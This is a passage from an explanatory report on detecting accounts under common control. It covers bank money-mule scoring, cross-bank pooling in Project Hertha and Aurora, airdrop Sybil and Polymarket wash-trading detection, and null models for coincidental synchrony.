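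According to the ministry's reply, reproduced in TaxGuru's *Govt Deploys AI to Combat Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), the tool uses transaction data, customer profiles and "ecosystem learning" to give each account a risk score. Rajesh George (2026), in the Malayalam-language newspaper *Mathrubhumi*, reports that it also tracks IP addresses and devices. Those records could in principle link accounts to one another, but the ministry mentions only account scores. Each bank decides how to handle high-scoring accounts.

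Few accuracy figures are public. Moneycontrol reported that Pati, an RBI official, said Canara Bank had reached 95% accuracy, but it did not define the measure. If accuracy means the share of all accounts classified correctly, flagging no accounts in the RBIH dataset would score higher, at 97.4%. Asia Insurance Post gives a more useful figure, quoting Pati as saying that 90% of alerts are correct, while 80% of those on other platforms are false positives. That would be a precision of 90% instead of 20%. Neither figure shows how many mules the tool misses.

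In November 2025, the RBI's governor said that MuleHunter.AI was detecting 20,000 mule accounts a month, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025). If that number counts alerts and 10% of them are wrong, the tool wrongly flags about 2,000 accounts each month.

The consequences for those customers could be serious. Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026) describes a September proposal to let banks immediately hold amounts linked to fraud and give customers 20 days to explain the transactions. At the end of November, V³ Aware's *RBI issues amendment directions on suspected money mule accounts* reported that the RBI had issued directions on such accounts.

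### A mule score does not identify the controller

GEM, the models in the RBIH study, OCBC's system and MuleHunter.AI all score individual accounts or customers, while lockstep methods return groups. Ahmad and Deodhar state that their unit of prediction is "the account, not the ring".

Suppose 20 accounts each have a score of 0.3, below the 0.8 at which OCBC raises an alert. A system that considers accounts one by one would send none of them to an analyst. A lockstep method could still flag all 20 if they had repeatedly paid the same unusual payees within the same hours. Individual scores also can't show whether three accounts at 0.95 belong to one gang or to three.

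Information about neighbors doesn't remove this ambiguity, because addresses and counterparties in the RBIH graph have no features of their own. The model can use whether accounts share an address, but not which address it is. Members of two rings with the same structure and the same kinds of accounts and transactions would get essentially the same scores, so an analyst couldn't tell the rings apart by score.

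The models are also trained to recognize accounts that have moved criminal money, rather than accounts under common control. The holder of a confirmed mule account may have acted alone, lent the account to a friend or followed a gang's orders. If one person secretly runs 50 accounts to collect sign-up bonuses and none of them has moved criminal money, a perfect mule detector would give all 50 a low score, even though they share a controller.

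A bank could use both approaches in turn, starting as LEAS does from accounts it already suspects, then searching for others that used the same devices or paid the same payees at about the same times. The search would cover only accounts whose records the bank can see. It would also have to allow for habits that mules share. Pati said that mule transactions are most frequent between 11 p.m. and 1 a.m., so accounts used by unrelated gangs will often be active at the same time. A shared phone or rare payee would be better evidence than timing that two accounts have the same controller.

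Little public evidence shows how well such a search would work. Ahmad and Deodhar leave the scoring of connected groups to future work. FlowScope's test compared its result with only one real laundering group, which had 18 accounts.

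## Who can see the group when its accounts are at different banks?

Suppose one controller runs 60 accounts, five at each of twelve banks, and all 60 pay the same six payees in one week. With the illustrative CopyCatch settings used earlier and a one-week window, a group needs at least 20 accounts that share at least 5 payees. Each bank has only five of the accounts, so none finds a group. A payment operator, which runs the system banks use to send each other money, can see all 360 payments, and the accounts form a core three times the minimum size in its records.

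A bank could lower its minimum to five accounts, but it would then also flag families, flatmates and colleagues who pay the same few billers. If the minimum stays at 20, the controller can run 19 accounts at each of the twelve banks, 228 in all, without forming a core at any of them. Searching all the banks' payments together would lower that limit to 19.

The banks that hold the payees' accounts can see a little more. A bank with one of the six payees as a customer sees payments from all 60 accounts, but it sees only one payee that they share. A bank with five of the payees as customers could find the whole group by itself, so a careful controller would spread the payees over several banks too.

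Pooling the data also produces more coincidental matches. Twelve banks of equal size that search together compare about twelve times as many pairs of customers as they would in twelve separate searches. Thresholds that suit one bank may therefore be too low for the pooled data.

### A simulated payment system

Project Hertha, run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the Bank of England, tested how much a payment operator's view adds to what banks can find on their own. The BIS Innovation Hub published the results in June 2025 in *Identifying financial crime patterns in real-time retail payment systems*. No suitable real data existed, so the project team trained generative models on anonymized bank records to produce 1.8 million artificial accounts with 308 million transactions over one year. The team matched the artificial customers to British statistics on income and spending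 and divided them among eight artificial banks.

The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In a fan-in scheme, for example, many accounts pay one, and in a fan-out scheme one account pays many. In the training data, 1% of accounts were illicit. If the share was the same in the whole data set, the average scheme had about nine accounts. CopyCatch with a minimum group size of 20 accounts would miss a scheme of that size even with data on every payment.

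Each artificial bank had full data on its own customers across all their payment methods. The operator had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment in its system, along with pseudonyms for the sender and receiver. Those fields are enough for a lockstep search, but the team didn't test one. Its main results come from XGBoost, which learns from labeled cases and is one of the tree methods that Ahmad and Deodhar tried on Indian mule accounts.

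The team trained the models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months of data and tested them on the last three months. It withheld the labels for the other three types to imitate crimes that no bank had seen before.

### What the percentages measure

The headline figures in the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha* (2025) are that banks found 12% more illicit accounts with the operator's help, and did 26% better on new patterns. Both are relative improvements in recall. In every case, the models flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts:

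| Type of scheme | Found by banks alone | Found by operator alone | Found by banks using operator's scores | Relative gain over banks alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 52% | 48% | 57% | 9% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% | 26% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% | 12% |

The 12% is therefore a rise of five percentage points, from 44% to 49% of all illicit accounts. The 26% is a rise of eight points. (The rounded figures give 24%.)

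The team published no false positive rate for these results, but we can estimate it from the other figures. Suppose that 1,000 of every 100,000 accounts in the test were illicit, as in the training data. The models also flagged 1,000. The banks alone would then have flagged 440 illicit accounts and 560 innocent ones. With the operator's scores, they would have flagged 490 illicit accounts and 510 innocent ones. Precision would have risen from 44% to 49%, and the false positive rate would have fallen from about 0.57% to 0.52%. A model trained without labels found 5% to 8% of the illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of its flags were wrong, which fits this estimate.

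The report gives what it calls false positive rates for the operator working alone, but each is the share of flagged accounts that were innocent, not the share of innocent accounts that were flagged. Among the 500 accounts with the highest scores, 5% were innocent. At the loosest setting the report mentions, the operator found 51% of the illicit accounts, and 73% of the accounts it flagged were innocent.

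The overall gain is less certain when measured by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. In the main results, average precision rises from 0.44 for the banks alone to 0.50 with the operator's scores. But the banks' own figure is 0.48 in a later chart, which would make the gain only about 4%.

The improvement also depends on how banks use the operator's scores. Banks that relied only on them would have done worse than with their own monitoring, because the operator knows little about each customer. The best results came when each bank fed the score into its own model, which learned from past investigations when to give it weight.

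The operator's view helped most with schemes that involved many accounts at several banks, like the 60 accounts in the example, and for some of these it doubled detection accuracy. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash. A newer model, UniTTab, raised the operator's average precision on new schemes from 0.10 to 0.23. UniTTab is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, adapted to tables of transactions.

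### The dependence on labels

Without labels, the operator could find few of the illicit accounts. Isolation Forest, which flags records that are easy to separate from the rest, found 6% of them, compared with 39% for XGBoost, which learns from labels. Flagging 1% of accounts at random would have found about 1%.

This is a warning for lockstep detection, which also works without labels. But it doesn't measure how well lockstep detection would do, because Isolation Forest looks for unusual accounts, while a lockstep search looks for accounts that resemble one another.

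In the simulation, the team knew every illicit account because it had created them all. Real banks have no such list, so an operator would depend on them to report what their investigations found. The BIS Innovation Hub suggests that an operator without past cases could start with synthetic examples, or ask banks and the police for confirmed ones.

Experts also designed the schemes in the data, so the test only measures how well the models detect crimes that experts have thought of. The data include no corporate accounts, although a company that pays its staff on the last day of the month produces a fan-out much like a launderer's. False alarms could therefore be more common in practice than in the test. The team describes the gain in detection as "material, but small" and presents the operator's analysis as a supplement to the banks' monitoring.

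Like the mule models, Hertha's models score accounts one at a time, so the twelve banks couldn't tell from high scores alone that the 60 accounts belong together. The team suggests that alerts could list the other banks involved in a suspected scheme. It also proposes work on tracing other accounts from a confirmed one, as LEAS did on YouTube.

### Pooling across borders

An earlier BIS project compared pooling data within one country with pooling it across several. The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora Phase 2* reports that its artificial data set covers more than 155,000 accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. According to *Project Aurora* (2023), the best model found about 60% of the launderers when each country pooled its own data and about 75% when all the countries shared one pool. It found 70% in a hybrid arrangement, in which countries kept their payments data at home but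 trained a model together.

Aurora claims much larger gains than Hertha, with three times as many launderers found and up to 80% fewer false alarms. Its baseline was banks that worked alone and used fixed rules, which found at most 25% of the launderers. Much of the improvement came from replacing the rules. Machine learning cut false alarms by about 40% without pooling, and a national view of the payments increased the reduction to about 75%. Hertha's isolated banks already used machine learning, so its 12% is a better guide to what an operator's view adds.

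Aurora also tested ways to protect the pooled data. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, but the encrypted payments took up too much memory to use it throughout. The team therefore encrypted only the details that identify people, such as account numbers, and added random noise to the transactions. Detection seems to have fallen modestly from the baseline, in which the best model found about 80% of the launderers with a cross-border view of unprotected data.

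Federated learning protects privacy more strongly. Each bank trains the model on its own customers and shares only the resulting updates, so no payment records leave the bank. In Aurora, this improved detection within each institution but could miss links between institutions. In the twelve-bank example, each bank would have a better model but would still see only five of the group's accounts.

### Who may pool the data in 2026

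Most current arrangements let banks exchange information about a customer only after one bank has grounds for suspicion. They can help banks investigate a group once one of its accounts has attracted attention, but they would not reveal the 60 accounts if the five at each bank looked ordinary.

Singapore's COSMIC works this way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, launched it in April 2024 with six large banks. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime* lists the three risks it covers: misuse of companies and other legal persons, misuse of trade finance, and proliferation financing (paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction). Sharing is voluntary, and a bank may share a customer's information only if the customer shows defined "red flags", according to IBS Intelligence's *MAS unveils COSMIC to tackle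 money laundering and terrorism financing*. In its first year, COSMIC led banks to close more than 1,150 accounts and helped uncover two suspicious networks, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore tough on financial crime but some improvements needed*. Singapore Polytechnic's *Singapore Expands Financial Crime Information-Sharing Network* (2026) reports that MAS plans to add more banks and types of crime over the next two years.

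MAS is also running a trial that is closer to Hertha. It pools transaction data from five banks and protects the data with strict access controls and hashing, which replaces details with codes, according to MLex's *Singapore central bank pilots cross-bank AI to detect scams earlier* (2026). If all five banks turned the same payee into the same code, a lockstep search could find shared payees without identifying them. But MAS will delete all the data when the project ends, according to Global Relay's *Singapore launches initiative to harness AI in fight against financial crime*.

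The European Union is about to require banks and other payment providers to join sharing arrangements and exchange data, though again only when they have objectively justified reasons to suspect a user of fraud (Arnal, 2026, *Sharing Fraud Intelligence under the Payment Services Regulation*). They may share details of the suspicious behavior, the account and the transaction, and may keep what they receive for up to five years. Before they start, they must jointly assess the privacy risks. A provider may not close an account solely because of another provider's warning without first assessing it. The regulation creates no central database.

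These rules are not yet in force. A committee of the European Parliament approved them on December 1, and the final vote is due on December 14, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). They will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so not before September 2028.

In France, payment providers can already report suspicious accounts to a platform run by the central bank and look up accounts that others have reported. If one bank in the example reported a payee, the other eleven could check which of their own customers had paid it. EuroDaT, a European trustee for banks' data, lets banks compare information even before they suspect anyone. Arnal sees this as a way to fill the gap left by the suspicion requirement, but considers its governance uncertain.

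Dutch banks have tried to share transaction data more broadly, through Transaction Monitoring Netherlands. The consultancy Projective Group (2025) counts it among the initiatives that failed, but expects new EU rules on money laundering to leave more room for such projects. From July 10, 2027, those rules allow partnerships for sharing information "within clear limits", according to the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA, 2026). AMLA and the European Data Protection Board are still writing the guidelines explaining those limits.

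The United Kingdom has come closest to Hertha's design. Arnal describes a system that analyzes payments across the country's entire instant-payment network, and a common format for fraud data. A network operator doesn't have to collect payments from the banks because they already pass through its system, but it needs permission to analyze them. The BIS Innovation Hub says any system like Hertha's would need the consent of the banks, which are legally responsible for the data, and ultimately of their customers.

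Even with permission, an operator can search only payments that go through its own system. If the 60 accounts paid three of the payees by instant transfer and the other three by card, the operator of the instant-payment system would find only three shared payees, two short of the minimum.

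## What has been found where every transaction is public?

A public blockchain is a shared record of transactions that anyone can download, including the time and amount of every transfer. In banking, only the payment operator can see this data. According to Crypto News Australia's *Study Finds One-Quarter of Polymarket Trading May Be Artificial*, researchers could analyze trading on the prediction market Polymarket because it runs on a blockchain, but not on its competitor Kalshi, which doesn't publish its transaction data.

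Accounts on a blockchain, called wallets or addresses, cost almost nothing to open and usually require no identity check, so one person can run thousands of them. The record contains no names, IP addresses or devices, so it is a good test of how much transactions alone can reveal about common control. Checking the results is harder, because no public list shows who owns which wallets.

### Wallets that collect free tokens

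New blockchain projects often reward early users with an airdrop, a giveaway of tokens that recipients can sell. Each eligible wallet gets a share, so a person with 100 wallets can collect 100 shares. Liu and Zhu (2022), in *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, studied the airdrop of Hop Protocol, a service for moving tokens between Ethereum and other blockchains. A wallet qualified if it had made at least two transactions and transferred at least $1,000. Hop's team identified 10,253 of the 43,058 qualifying wallets as Sybils by looking for small groups of wallets with no transactions connecting them to the rest. Hop then published its data and offered rewards to anyone who found more.

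Liu and Zhu compared wallets by the order in which they used Hop's functions, ignoring when they used them. For each wallet, they listed every pair of actions in the order they occurred, then calculated the Jaccard similarity of two wallets' lists. A wallet that sends, converts and stakes tokens has three pairs: send–convert, send–stake and convert–stake. If another wallet does the same but adds a different action in the middle, it has six pairs, including those three, so the similarity is 3/6, or 0.5. A wallet that performs the three original actions in reverse has a similarity of 0 to the first. A bot that inserts random actions can therefore lower the similarity but not reduce it to 0.

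The clustering algorithm DBSCAN then grouped wallets that had several close neighbors and left out the rest. It found 65 clusters on Ethereum, 24 on Arbitrum and 11 on Gnosis. The clusters were not sharply separated. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means compact groups far apart, they scored 0.24 on Ethereum and 0.41 on both Arbitrum and Gnosis.

Similar activity is weak evidence by itself, because many users may have followed the same online tutorial, so Liu and Zhu also looked at where the wallets' money came from. Every wallet needs tokens to pay transaction fees. A controller can send them from one central wallet to all the others, forming a star, or from each wallet to the next, forming a chain. In one star, 20 wallets had each moved about one token at a time through Hop, in nearly the same sequence, and the central wallet had moved about two at a time.

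That group very probably had one controller, but Liu and Zhu present only case studies and don't report precision or recall. Stars can also form innocently, because crypto exchanges pay out withdrawals to unrelated customers from a few large wallets. Liu and Zhu removed exchanges' wallets from the graph, but any they failed to recognize could make ordinary customers look like Sybils. A controller could also exploit the removal by funding each wallet with a separate withdrawal from an exchange, which would hide the wallets' common source of money.

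### Learning from wallets already labeled

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops*, trained a classifier on known Sybils instead. Several of them work at the crypto exchange Binance, and their data came from an airdrop connected with BAB, a nontransferable token for customers who had passed Binance's identity check. Binance had labeled 23,240 of the 193,701 addresses in the dataset (12%) as Sybils, so the identity check had evidently not kept them out.

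For each address, the method traces token transfers two steps back, to the addresses that sent it tokens and those that sent tokens to them, and two steps forward in the same way. It summarizes the amounts of all these transactions with statistics such as the minimum, maximum and average, and adds up how many connections the addresses have. The timing features come only from the address itself and record when it first received tokens for fees, first made a transaction and first took part in a qualifying activity. All 75 features go into LightGBM, the tree method that OCBC uses to find mule accounts.

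| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 62% | 3% | 0.06 |
| Decision tree | 73% | 76% | 0.74 |
| LightGBM with simpler features | 78% | 72% | 0.75 |
| Clustering method from the company Trusta | 80% | 82% | 0.81 |
| LightGBM with the 75 features | 94% | 92% | 0.93 |

Two of the five methods use LightGBM, so most of the difference in their scores must come from the features. If the best method scored as well on the whole dataset, it would find about 21,300 of the Sybil addresses and wrongly flag about 1,300 others, a false positive rate of about 0.8%.

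The three starting dates were among the ten most influential features, since a controller's wallets tend to become active together. But a model that uses calendar dates may learn that wallets from a certain week were usually Sybils, which doesn't help with the next airdrop. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their model depends on features of its dataset. For a new dataset, they suggest creating preliminary labels with unsupervised methods and then applying the classifier.

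### When clustering produces the labels

Binance had created its labels in a similar way. Its staff identified suspected Sybils through manual analysis and clustering, took back their rewards and let the owners appeal. Binance treated an address as a confirmed Sybil if its owner did not appeal or lost the appeal. The classifier's high scores therefore partly measure how well it reproduces the earlier clustering.

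Scores measured against an official Sybil list can be misleading. In an invented example, a clustering rule finds 80 of 100 real Sybil wallets and also flags 10 innocent ones whose owners never appeal, so the official list has 90 wallets. A classifier that copies the rule exactly scores 100% precision and recall against that list, although its true precision is 89% and its true recall is 80%. A perfect classifier, which flags all 100 Sybils and nothing else, would seem worse. Its measured precision would be 80%, because the 20 Sybils missing from the list would count as false positives, and its measured recall would be 89%.

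Appeals can remove innocent wallets from a list, but they can't add Sybils that the rule missed. Some owners will also give up a small reward rather than appeal. In the comparison with Trusta, the labels could favor the method closer to Binance's original clustering.

Errors in one project's list of Sybils can also spread to other projects. Liu and Zhu report that later projects copied Hop's list and disqualified the same addresses. They consider this inappropriate because an address can't be identified as a Sybil with any certainty unless both its activity and its transfers fit the pattern.

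*Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026) studies coordinated wallets on pump.fun, a site where people launch new tokens, and uses a validation method that needs no labels. According to the paper, clusters can depend on random choices in the algorithm, and combining many runs reduces this dependence. But a cluster that appears in every run could still consist of unrelated people with similar habits.

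### Wallets that trade with one another

Polymarket users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Wash trades are trades between accounts that have the same owner or are colluding. They raise the recorded volume without changing anyone's real position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two wallets that passed the same 7,291 shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour. Polymarket charged no transaction fees at the time, and many users expected an airdrop that would reward heavy trading.

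Wash traders trade with each other, so they don't need to share an outside target, such as a Page or a payee. Sirolly and colleagues therefore looked for wallets that usually close the positions they open and trade mostly with other wallets that do the same. Closing positions isn't suspicious by itself, because market makers, who continually offer to buy and sell, often do it too, but they trade with everyone.

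Each wallet's starting score, x⁰, is the share of its trading that took place in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when no more than 0.5% of its peak size remains. The method then updates all the scores repeatedly:

x ← ½(x⁰ + Bx)

Here x is the list of current scores, and B is a table showing what fraction of each wallet's trading was with each other wallet. A wallet's new score is halfway between its starting score and the volume-weighted average score of its trading partners. The scores always settle, which took 12 rounds on Polymarket.

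Two wallets that trade only with each other and both start at 1 stay at 1, because ½(1 + 1) = 1. Another wallet also starts at 1 but trades only with a market maker. The market maker starts at 0.1 and does a tenth of its trading with this wallet and the rest with wallets whose scores we hold at 0. If a is the wallet's final score and m is the market maker's, then

a = ½(1 + m)

m = ½(0.1 + 0.1a)

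The solution is a = 0.54 and m = 0.08. The wallet closes every position it opens, but trading with an ordinary market maker cuts its score almost in half.

The method flags a trade if both wallets' scores are above a threshold between 0.8 and 0.99. For each market, it chooses the threshold with the least spillover, which is the share of the suspected wallets' trading volume that involves outsiders. If spillover is above 10% at every threshold in that range, it flags nothing in that market.

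This condition is stricter than it may seem. If each wallet in a group does 90% of its trading with other members, the spillover is 18%, because a trade inside the group counts toward two members' totals but adds to the volume only once. If no other suspicious wallets are active in the market, the group goes undetected unless its members do about 95% of their trading with one another.

### A quarter of the shares traded

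Sirolly and colleagues applied the method to 29 billion shares traded between November 2022 and October 2025, and it flagged 24% of them. The percentage flagged each week began to climb in mid-2024 and peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024. It fell below 5% by May 2025, then rose to about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, sports markets had the highest percentage flagged, at 45%, compared with 17% for elections and 3% for cryptocurrency.

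These percentages measure the number of shares traded, not their dollar value. A wash trader can generate high volume cheaply by trading shares that cost a fraction of a cent. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, people traded 326.5 million shares worth only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of those shares.

Sirolly and colleagues stress that their results are estimates because no ground truth shows which trades were wash trades. The total also depends on the threshold, with 18% of all shares flagged at a fixed threshold of 0.99 and 29% at 0.9. In the three largest markets, all about Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, the method flagged nothing because the spillover was too high. Fortune (2024) reported that the research firm Chaos Labs had put wash trading at about a third of the volume in the presidential market. The lack of flagged trades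 in these three markets may only mean that the method couldn't separate wash traders from other traders.

Two findings suggest that the method doesn't flag many honest trades. Even with a fixed threshold of 0.8, it found almost no wash trading before June 2024, although plenty of honest people were trading. Wallets with high scores were also more likely to close positions quickly, even though the method doesn't use the timing of trades. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of those with scores of at least 0.9 typically did so in less than a minute, compared with 6% of those with scores below 0.8. But fast automated traders can be honest, so speed alone doesn't prove wash trading.

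### Groups it caught and groups it missed

To get some idea of recall, Sirolly and colleagues assembled 18 groups of suspected wash traders using other clues, including direct transfers of money between wallets and similar display names. The method's results varied widely:

| Group | Wallets | Trading inside the group | Inside trading flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups linked by transfers | 1,028 | Over 99% | 99.9% |
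| "Fantasy" | 514 | 99.8% | 94.4% |
| "TenChar" | 43,011 | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| "81chain" | 1,823 | 85.0% | 56.0% |
| "TwoTrade" | 890 | 99.8% | 8.7% |
| "monasa" | 1,816 | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The evidence of common control is strongest for the wallets in the first row. Sirolly and colleagues traced their money back to a single wallet, which had sent about $5,000 to each of six others within four hours. They added wallets to some other groups because those wallets traded almost exclusively with existing members. The method gives high scores for the same behavior, so its success with those groups is partly circular.

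The wallet monasa shows how to avoid detection. It repeatedly sold 12,000 shares to three other wallets and bought them back, using three new partners each round and always keeping at least 3,000 shares. After 280 rounds it had traded 6.7 million shares. Sirolly and colleagues warn that wash traders could avoid ever closing a position by keeping such a reserve until the market closes. A central wallet that did this would start with a score of 0. If its partners started at 1 and everyone traded only within the group, the scores would settle at 1/3 for the central wallet and 2/3 for the partners, both well below the lowest threshold.

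The accounts' opening times reveal this group, since all 1,811 of monasa's partners in these trades joined Polymarket within 18 minutes of one another. Sirolly and colleagues suggest that a future version could use the gap between wallets' creation times as part of the starting score. A controller who knew this could open the wallets gradually, but would have to prepare them well in advance.

### How later studies use the estimate

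Several 2026 papers had to remove wash trades before studying Polymarket's prices. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, used Sirolly and colleagues' method with the same settings and flagged 13.8% of shares. They calculated scores only from the markets they were studying, which were on geopolitical events, so the figure doesn't show that wash trading had fallen from 24%. Restricting the data also makes the scores less reliable, because two strangers may happen to open and close positions against each other in one quiet market but are unlikely to do so in every market they use.

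*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a simpler filter. For each buyer, it squares the share of trading done with each counterparty, adds up the squares, and excludes the buyer if the total is 0.5 or more. A wallet that trades with only one other scores 1 and is excluded, even if it has made just a single honest purchase. A wallet that divides its trades equally among ten wallets with the same owner scores 0.1 and passes.

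Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, calculated a lower bound instead. He counted only trades where a wallet traded with itself, or where two wallets traded and then swapped roles within 128 blockchain blocks (about four minutes). Across 600 markets in February and March 2026, the median share was 1% and the highest was 22%.

The gap between this median and the earlier 24% has several possible causes. The periods differ, a median gives small markets as much weight as large ones, and Dubach's rule misses any pattern that involves more than two wallets. The rule's short time limit could also matter. When Sirolly and colleagues counted only pairs of wallets that opened and closed positions against each other, those pairs accounted for 14.6% of all shares. Requiring both steps to happen within three minutes cut this to 7.5%.

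None of these filters can find a person who uses several wallets without trading between them. Fan and colleagues point out that if one person can trade from several accounts, profits are concentrated among even fewer people than the account data suggest.

### One French trader with several accounts

The best-known case came to light shortly before the 2024 US presidential election. Four Polymarket accounts, named Fredi9999, Theo4, PrincessCaro and Michie, had bet about $30 million on a Trump victory. The blockchain analysis firm Arkham Intelligence told The Wall Street Journal that they probably belonged to one person. All four had received their money through the crypto exchange Kraken, placed frequent bets on Trump, and increased the size of those bets at the same time.

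The timing helped raise suspicion but couldn't prove that one person controlled the accounts, because Kraken has many customers and plenty of people were betting more on Trump as the election approached. Polymarket then investigated, contacted the trader and announced that one French national controlled all four accounts. He later confirmed this to the Journal. He said he had started with one account and opened the others because traders stopped offering him good prices when they saw it buying.

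The wash-trading method would not have linked these accounts. It gives a starting score of 0 to any wallet that buys shares and holds them until the result, no matter how many other wallets its owner has. Four accounts are also far below SynchroTrap's minimum of 200.

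## How often do unrelated accounts move together?

The French trader's four accounts raised their bets on Trump at the same time, but so did many unrelated people. A match like this is less suspicious the more often accounts without a common controller also match. That rate would be easy to calculate if people acted at random moments, but they don't, and the actual rate is very different from the one calculated that way.

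### Five bills in one month

Suppose a bank has 10 million customers who each pay the same five billers once in a 720-hour month, at independent random moments. Two customers' payments to one biller match if they fall within an hour of each other. The chance of a match at one biller is 1 − (719/720)², or about 0.0028. The chance of a match at all five is the fifth power of that, about 1.6 × 10⁻¹³. Ten million customers form about 5 × 10¹³ pairs, so we expect about 8 pairs to match at all five by luck.

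Suppose instead that everyone pays at random moments within the same ten hours after payday. The chance of a match at one biller rises to 1 − (9/10)², or 0.19, and the chance at all five rises to about 0.00025. The expected number of matching pairs is now about 12 billion, although the customers are still unconnected.

Large groups would match too. With the ten hours divided into one-hour slots, five billers give 100,000 (10⁵) possible combinations, and an average of 100 customers share each one. A CopyCatch search with the earlier illustrative settings (at least 20 accounts and five shared payees) would flag nearly all of these customers.

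A null model, which describes how accounts would behave without coordination, therefore has to resemble real behavior. An investigator who assumed that accounts at this bank act at random times would underestimate the number of coincidences by a factor of more than a billion.

### Investors who bought Nokia on the same days

Tumminello, Lillo and colleagues (2011), in *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity*, looked for synchrony among ordinary investors. They used Finland's central register of shareholdings, which records individual investors' trades, to study trading in Nokia shares on 1,300 days between 1998 and 2003. Of the 164,130 investors who traded the stock, they kept the 11,385 who had done so on at least 20 days. For each day, they recorded only whether an investor had mainly bought, mainly sold, or bought and sold about equally.

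They then built a statistically validated network, a method from *Statistically validated networks in bipartite complex systems* (2010). It links two investors only if they acted on the same days more often than chance would explain. The null model keeps the number of days on which each investor acted but assumes that those days were random. If one investor bought on N₁ of T days and the other on N₂, the chance of exactly x shared days is

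C(N₁, x) × C(T − N₁, N₂ − x) ÷ C(T, N₂),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The p-value is the chance of at least as many shared days as the investors actually had.

Suppose two investors each bought on 20 of the 1,300 days, chosen at random. They would share 0.3 days on average, and the chance of sharing three or more would be about 0.3%, which is below the common 1% threshold for significance. But 11,385 investors form about 65 million pairs. If they all bought this way, about 195,000 pairs would share three or more days by chance.

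*A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) explains why running so many tests requires a correction. The strictest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 1% threshold by the number of tests. Tumminello and colleagues compared three kinds of trading day for each investor, which gave nine combinations per pair and 583 million tests in all. The p-value had to be below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, so the two investors in the example would need nine shared buying days instead of three.

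They also tried a looser correction, the false discovery rate (FDR), which allows some false links as long as they make up only a small share of those accepted. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is below its rank times the Bonferroni limit, and accepts every result up to that point.

| | Bonferroni | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Investors with at least one link | 3,118 (27%) | 10,435 (92%) |
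| Linked pairs | 36,664 | 330,404 |
| Largest connected component | 2,537 investors | 10,389 investors |
| Largest cluster after community detection | 527 investors | 3,000 investors |

Even with the strict correction, more than a quarter of these investors had at least one partner whose trading days matched theirs too often for the null model to explain. In 55% of the linked pairs, the investors matched on both buying and selling days. Some clusters consisted mostly of day traders, while others had unusually many households, public bodies or financial firms. Tumminello and colleagues suggest that members of a cluster used very similar strategies, but they didn't investigate why.

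Some investors may have shared an adviser or a controller, but it would be absurd to infer that one controller ran all 2,537 accounts in the largest component. SynchroTrap also groups accounts by connected components, so links this loose would make its clusters meaningless.

Some of the apparent synchrony may come from assuming that all days are alike. Suppose the two investors bought only on days when Nokia was in the news, and there were 100 such days. They would then share four buying days on average, and the chance of sharing nine or more would be about 1 in 250. If all 1,300 days were equally likely, the chance would be about 1 in a trillion. Tumminello and colleagues considered it acceptable to treat all days alike because the number of active investors varied only moderately from day to day. *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*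 (2026) uses a stricter benchmark model, which would also preserve the number of investors active on each day.

### Shuffling the real records

Researchers can also build a null model by shuffling real records, which keeps patterns that would be hard to describe in a formula. *Needles in a haystack* (Jaeger, Yeung and Lambiotte, 2025) did this with trades that executives, directors and major shareholders of US companies reported between 2014 and 2024. It linked two insiders at the same company if each had made at least eight trades, their trades overlapped in at least four different weeks, and their similarity score was above 0.8 out of 1. These criteria produced 7,007 links.

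The researchers then created 1,000 artificial datasets in each of two ways. In the first, insiders made their usual number of trades on random days when companies typically allow insiders to trade. These datasets averaged 19 links. In the second, the researchers kept every trade's real date but shuffled the insiders' names among trades at the same company in the same period. This preserved each company's bursts of trading, such as those after public news, and these datasets averaged about 1,450 links.

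The more realistic model therefore accounts for about a fifth of the links, while the simpler one accounts for almost none. The remaining links aren't all suspicious. In one cluster of 41 insiders, 36 belonged to the same family, which could mean illegal sharing of information, a lawful family decision or one person managing everyone's shares.

A realistic null model can also hide a controlled group. One company's group of 40 insiders stayed connected in all 1,000 shuffles, because they all traded at the same times and swapping their names changed nothing. The same would happen with a payee whose only customers were a controller's accounts. The burst of payments would appear in every shuffle, so it would look normal for that payee.

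Iannucci and colleagues found this trade-off in 26 labeled information operations. They tested each kind of action, such as using a hashtag or reposting, separately and randomized its timing in four ways. From the strength of the synchrony that remained, they predicted in how many cases a fast algorithm could easily detect the operation. They also measured how well one such algorithm recovered the labeled accounts:

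| What the random times preserve | Predicted easy to detect | Median F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The overall period of activity | 84% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 81% | 0.40 |
| Each account's dates and usual hours | 54% | 0.24 |
| When people acted on each item | 36% | 0.18 |

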